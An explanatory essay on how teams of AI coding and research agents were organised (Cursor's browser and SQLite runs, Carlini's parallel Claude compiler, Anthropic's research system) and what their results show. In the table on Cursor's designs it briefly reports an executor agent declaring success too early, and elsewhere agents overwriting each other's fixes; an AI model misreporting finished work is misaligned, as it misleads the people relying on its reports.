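Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, set a team of agents to build a web browser from scratch. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026), by Cursor engineer Wilson Lin, describes a first version of the team in which all agents had equal status. They coordinated through one shared file that listed who was doing what. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that two agents could not claim the same task. But agents held the lock for too long, failed to release it, or changed the file without it. Twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting.

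Cursor then removed the lock and rejected an agent's entry only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This worked better, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. None took responsibility for a hard problem or a complete feature, and the team worked for long periods without progress.

Cursor next tried three hierarchical designs, which Lin describes in *Towards self-driving codebases*:

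| Design | Who divided the work | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Equal agents | Each agent, using the shared file | Waiting for the lock, avoiding hard tasks |
| Planner, executor and workers | A planner set out the approach in advance, and an executor handed out tasks | The slowest worker held up each round, and agents could not correct a bad direction until the next one |
| Executor and workers | One executor planned, supervised, reviewed and merged | The executor stopped at random, did the work itself or declared success too early |
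| Several levels of planners | A root planner and its subplanners, each responsible for one area | Duplicate designs and competing edits, which Cursor described later |

The last design is hierarchical control with standing roles, since each subplanner stays responsible for its part of the project. Each worker receives one task and does not communicate with other workers. When a worker finishes, it reports to its planner what it did, what it found and where it departed from the instructions. Planners write no code. Lin later suggested that this division of work helps mainly because it keeps detail from filling a planner's limited memory, but Cursor did not test that explanation separately.

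The browser team ran for about a week and peaked at roughly 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) an hour. Simon Willison, a developer who interviewed Lin, put the total at nearly 30,000 commits, which averages at most about 180 an hour over a week. Lin acknowledged that the browser was far from a finished product.

Cursor's experience is evidence that someone needs to be responsible for the hard parts of a large project, but other things changed along with the hierarchy. Cursor rewrote its instructions as the project developed, and Lin judged that the instructions mattered more than the models or the software that ran the agents. One later run got several times more done, partly because the agents had split the code into self-contained packages and spent less time waiting for it to compile.

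Some forms of central checking slowed the work. Cursor first sent all finished work through one "integrator" agent, and hundreds of workers were soon queuing for it. Requiring every commit to be free of errors also caused severe delays, because many agents would rush to fix the same small mistake. Lin removed the integrator and accepted a low, steady error rate, with a final clean-up before release. He did not give a figure for that rate.

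### A flat team that built a compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes a flat team of sixteen agents, close in size to Cursor's twenty. The agents ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and, without a planner, wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for a processor. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file named after the task to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version control software made the second one choose another.

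This scheme gave each task its own lock, so agents working on different tasks did not have to wait for each other. Cursor's long waits may therefore have come more from its single lock than from flat control itself.

The work also suited a flat team because each failing test in a large set of test programs was a separate task with a clear measure of success. An agent could repair one feature without knowing much about what the others were doing. Once 99 percent of the tests passed, each agent took a different open-source program and tried to get it to compile.

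Progress stopped when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Having sixteen agents did not help because compiling the kernel was one huge task, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes.

Carlini divided the task again with the help of GCC, an established compiler that was known to work:

1. Each agent compiles a random selection of the kernel's files with the new compiler and the rest with GCC.
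2. If the kernel works, that selection did not reveal a bug.
3. If it fails, the agent switches some of the selected files to GCC and tries again, until it has narrowed down the cause.

If 20 of 2,000 files expose bugs, agents that each compile every file will all hit the same bug first, while an agent that tests 100 random files will hit one bug on average, usually a different one from its teammates'. Testing random subsets let the agents work in parallel again. They later needed another method for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

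Carlini, not the agents, came up with this division of work. He also gave some agents standing roles, such as removing duplicate code, improving the compiler's speed or writing documentation. No agent had authority over another, but Carlini did part of a planner's job. A planning agent might have noticed sooner that the agents were all stuck, though it might not have thought of using GCC.

After two weeks and just under $20,000, the team had written a 100,000-line compiler that could build Linux for three types of processor. It still needed GCC for one step on x86 processors, and its programs ran less efficiently than those GCC produced with all optimisation turned off. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that the compiler expert Chris Lattner reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Near the end of the project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini made the automatic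 checks stricter, whereas Cursor had loosened its own. Carlini did not repeat the project with a planner for comparison.

### A contest between two hierarchies

By July 2026, Cursor had redesigned its system and tested it against the old one. Lin writes in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that both systems had to recreate SQLite, a widely used database engine, from its 835-page manual. The agents had no internet access, and Cursor did not tell them about the tests it would use to score them. Both systems were hierarchies of planners and workers and ran with the same models and time limit.

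After four hours, the new system passed between 73 and 85 percent of the tests, depending on the models. The old system's runs ranged from 11 to 77 percent. The contrast was starkest with the model Grok 4.5:

| Grok 4.5 | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Length of run | Paused before two hours | Four hours |
| Conflicts between agents' edits | More than 70,000 | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
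| Code packages | 54 | 9 |

Many of the old system's problems began with its planners. Some unknowingly built the same component in different ways, and the old Grok run ended up with three separate packages for SQL, the database query language. Other planners knew about each other and kept changing the same files back and forth. People expect this duplication and conflict in flat teams, but here it occurred between managers.

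In the new system, planners had to settle design questions before delegating and record their decisions in shared documents. This adds sideways communication to a chain of command, much as Dodds and colleagues proposed for human organisations. Workers could also change core code outside their assignments without referring every change upward, provided they left an explanation.

Cursor also changed its view on conflicting edits. In January, Lin had written that workers could handle them themselves. The July post described workers as bad at it, because they tended to overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own. A neutral agent now resolves the conflicts. Unlike the old integrator, it acts only when edits conflict.

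The test shows that two hierarchies can perform very differently with the same models, but not which improvement mattered, because Cursor also added new forms of review, a guide written by the agents and its own version control system. Cursor reported one run for each combination of system and models.

Costs under the new system ranged from $1,339, with Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 as worker, to $10,565 with GPT-5.5 in both roles. GPT-5.5's workers cost 23 times as much as Composer's. The GPT-5.5 run used 14.7 billion tokens, compared with 2.6 billion for the run with Composer, so price per token explains only about a fourfold difference. The Decoder, however, attributes the gap almost entirely to prices. Cursor did not try a cheap planner with strong workers, the arrangement that did slightly better in Kim and colleagues' web-browsing test.

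### Anthropic's research system

Searching for information is usually easier to divide than writing a large program. In June 2025, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* described a product in which a lead agent plans the research, sends subagents to search in parallel and combines their findings. With Claude Opus 4 leading Claude Sonnet 4 subagents, the system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 percent on an internal test. Anthropic did not give the scores, so the improvement could have been from 10 to 19 percent or from 50 to 95 percent.

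The gain required many more tokens. Anthropic's multi-agent systems typically used nearly four times as many tokens as its single agents (about 15 times as many as a chat, compared with about 4 times). On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens alone explained 80 percent of the variation in performance. Much of the team's advantage may therefore have come from more searching and reading. Anthropic did not compare the system with a flat team. Kim and colleagues found that even agents that never communicated provided much of the gain on financial analysis.

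The lead agent's instructions to subagents were an early weakness of Anthropic's research system. According to *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* (2025), learn-anthropic.pages.dev's summary of Anthropic's post, a vague order such as "research the semiconductor shortage" led subagents to duplicate each other's work. Willison's *Anthropic* (2025) quotes other early mistakes, including starting 50 subagents for a simple question, searching endlessly for sources that did not exist, and distracting other agents with too many updates. Anthropic changed the instructions to give each subagent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. It also added rules for matching effort to the question.

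Anthropic later revised its general advice on such systems in *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (April 2026), which warns that a lead agent can become a bottleneck because it has to recognise when one subagent's discovery matters to another and pass it on. For research in which findings affect each other, the post suggests a flat design where agents read from and write to a shared store. For example, an agent studying academic papers could name an important researcher, and another could immediately look into that person's company.

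A shared store also keeps working if one agent stops. But agents may investigate the same lead twice or respond to each other's notes indefinitely, so the designer needs a rule for when they should stop. The post still recommends starting with a lead agent and subagents for most purposes. It gives no measurements to support either recommendation.

### Fewer agents, and many more

Developers disagreed from the start about whether to divide work among agents. In 2025, Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, argued against multi-agent systems. According to LangChain, Cognition used a few toy examples to show how hard it is to give every subagent the context it needs. Anthropic said at the time that most coding offered less parallel work than research did. Within a year, Cursor and Carlini ran large teams of coding agents, so advice based on one generation of models may soon be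 outdated.

Later advice has also favoured smaller teams. Anthropic argued in a January 2026 guide, summarised by gu-log (2026), that most people do not need several agents. In October, Anthropic advised that using fewer subagents, and giving the main agent information and tools only when it needs them, can improve quality and reduce cost and delay. *Building an internal agent* describes a developer who often thought a project needed subagents but kept finding a more natural alternative. The developer built support for subagents anyway and eventually found a use for it.

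Meanwhile, some teams have grown much larger. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reported in September that Claude had written the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Dozens of agents finished it in 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. They kept theorem statements and proofs in separate files, so an agent could rely on another's theorem without reading its proof. A computer could also check each proof automatically. This made the project unusually easy to divide once the agents had a plan.

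*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that two months later, a team of 1,000 agents reproduced a formal proof using general tools and a shared database. *1 000 agents IA et 30 heures pour vérifier un théorème* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports that one lead and 999 assistants finished in 30 hours, about nine times faster than the first team. The second team was much larger, had a newer model and was repeating work that had already succeeded, so the lead agent's contribution is unclear.

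### Why successes are hard to interpret

Engineers usually keep changing a system until it works, so the final design benefits from everything they learned from the earlier ones. Cursor did not retest equal agents with its later instructions, separate task files or better reviews. Its reports are therefore better evidence of how a particular design failed, which engineers can see directly in the logs, than of whether a hierarchy was the only solution.

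Companies also choose which runs to publish, so failures may go unreported. Cursor did disclose in a footnote that it had dropped GPT-5.6 Sol from the SQLite test after "runaway spirals", saying it had no time to adjust the prompts. The same post gives costs for running Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 "on their own", but Cursor graded those runs only informally, so they are not evidence that a mixed team did better work.

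Both companies have a commercial interest in the results. Cursor sells software for running fleets of agents, and Anthropic sells the tokens that large teams consume. Anthropic's advice to use fewer subagents goes against that interest, which makes it somewhat more credible, though the advice may also help Anthropic keep customers by getting them better results.

Measures of activity can mislead. Cursor's old Grok run made 68,000 commits in about two hours, about 70 times the new run's rate, but its agents mostly interfered with each other's work. The hidden SQLite tests are a better measure, and a developer could use them to compare a flat team with a hierarchy, with both given the same models, instructions and budget. Ten attempts with each design would cost about $27,000 in total if each attempt cost as much as Cursor's cheapest run.
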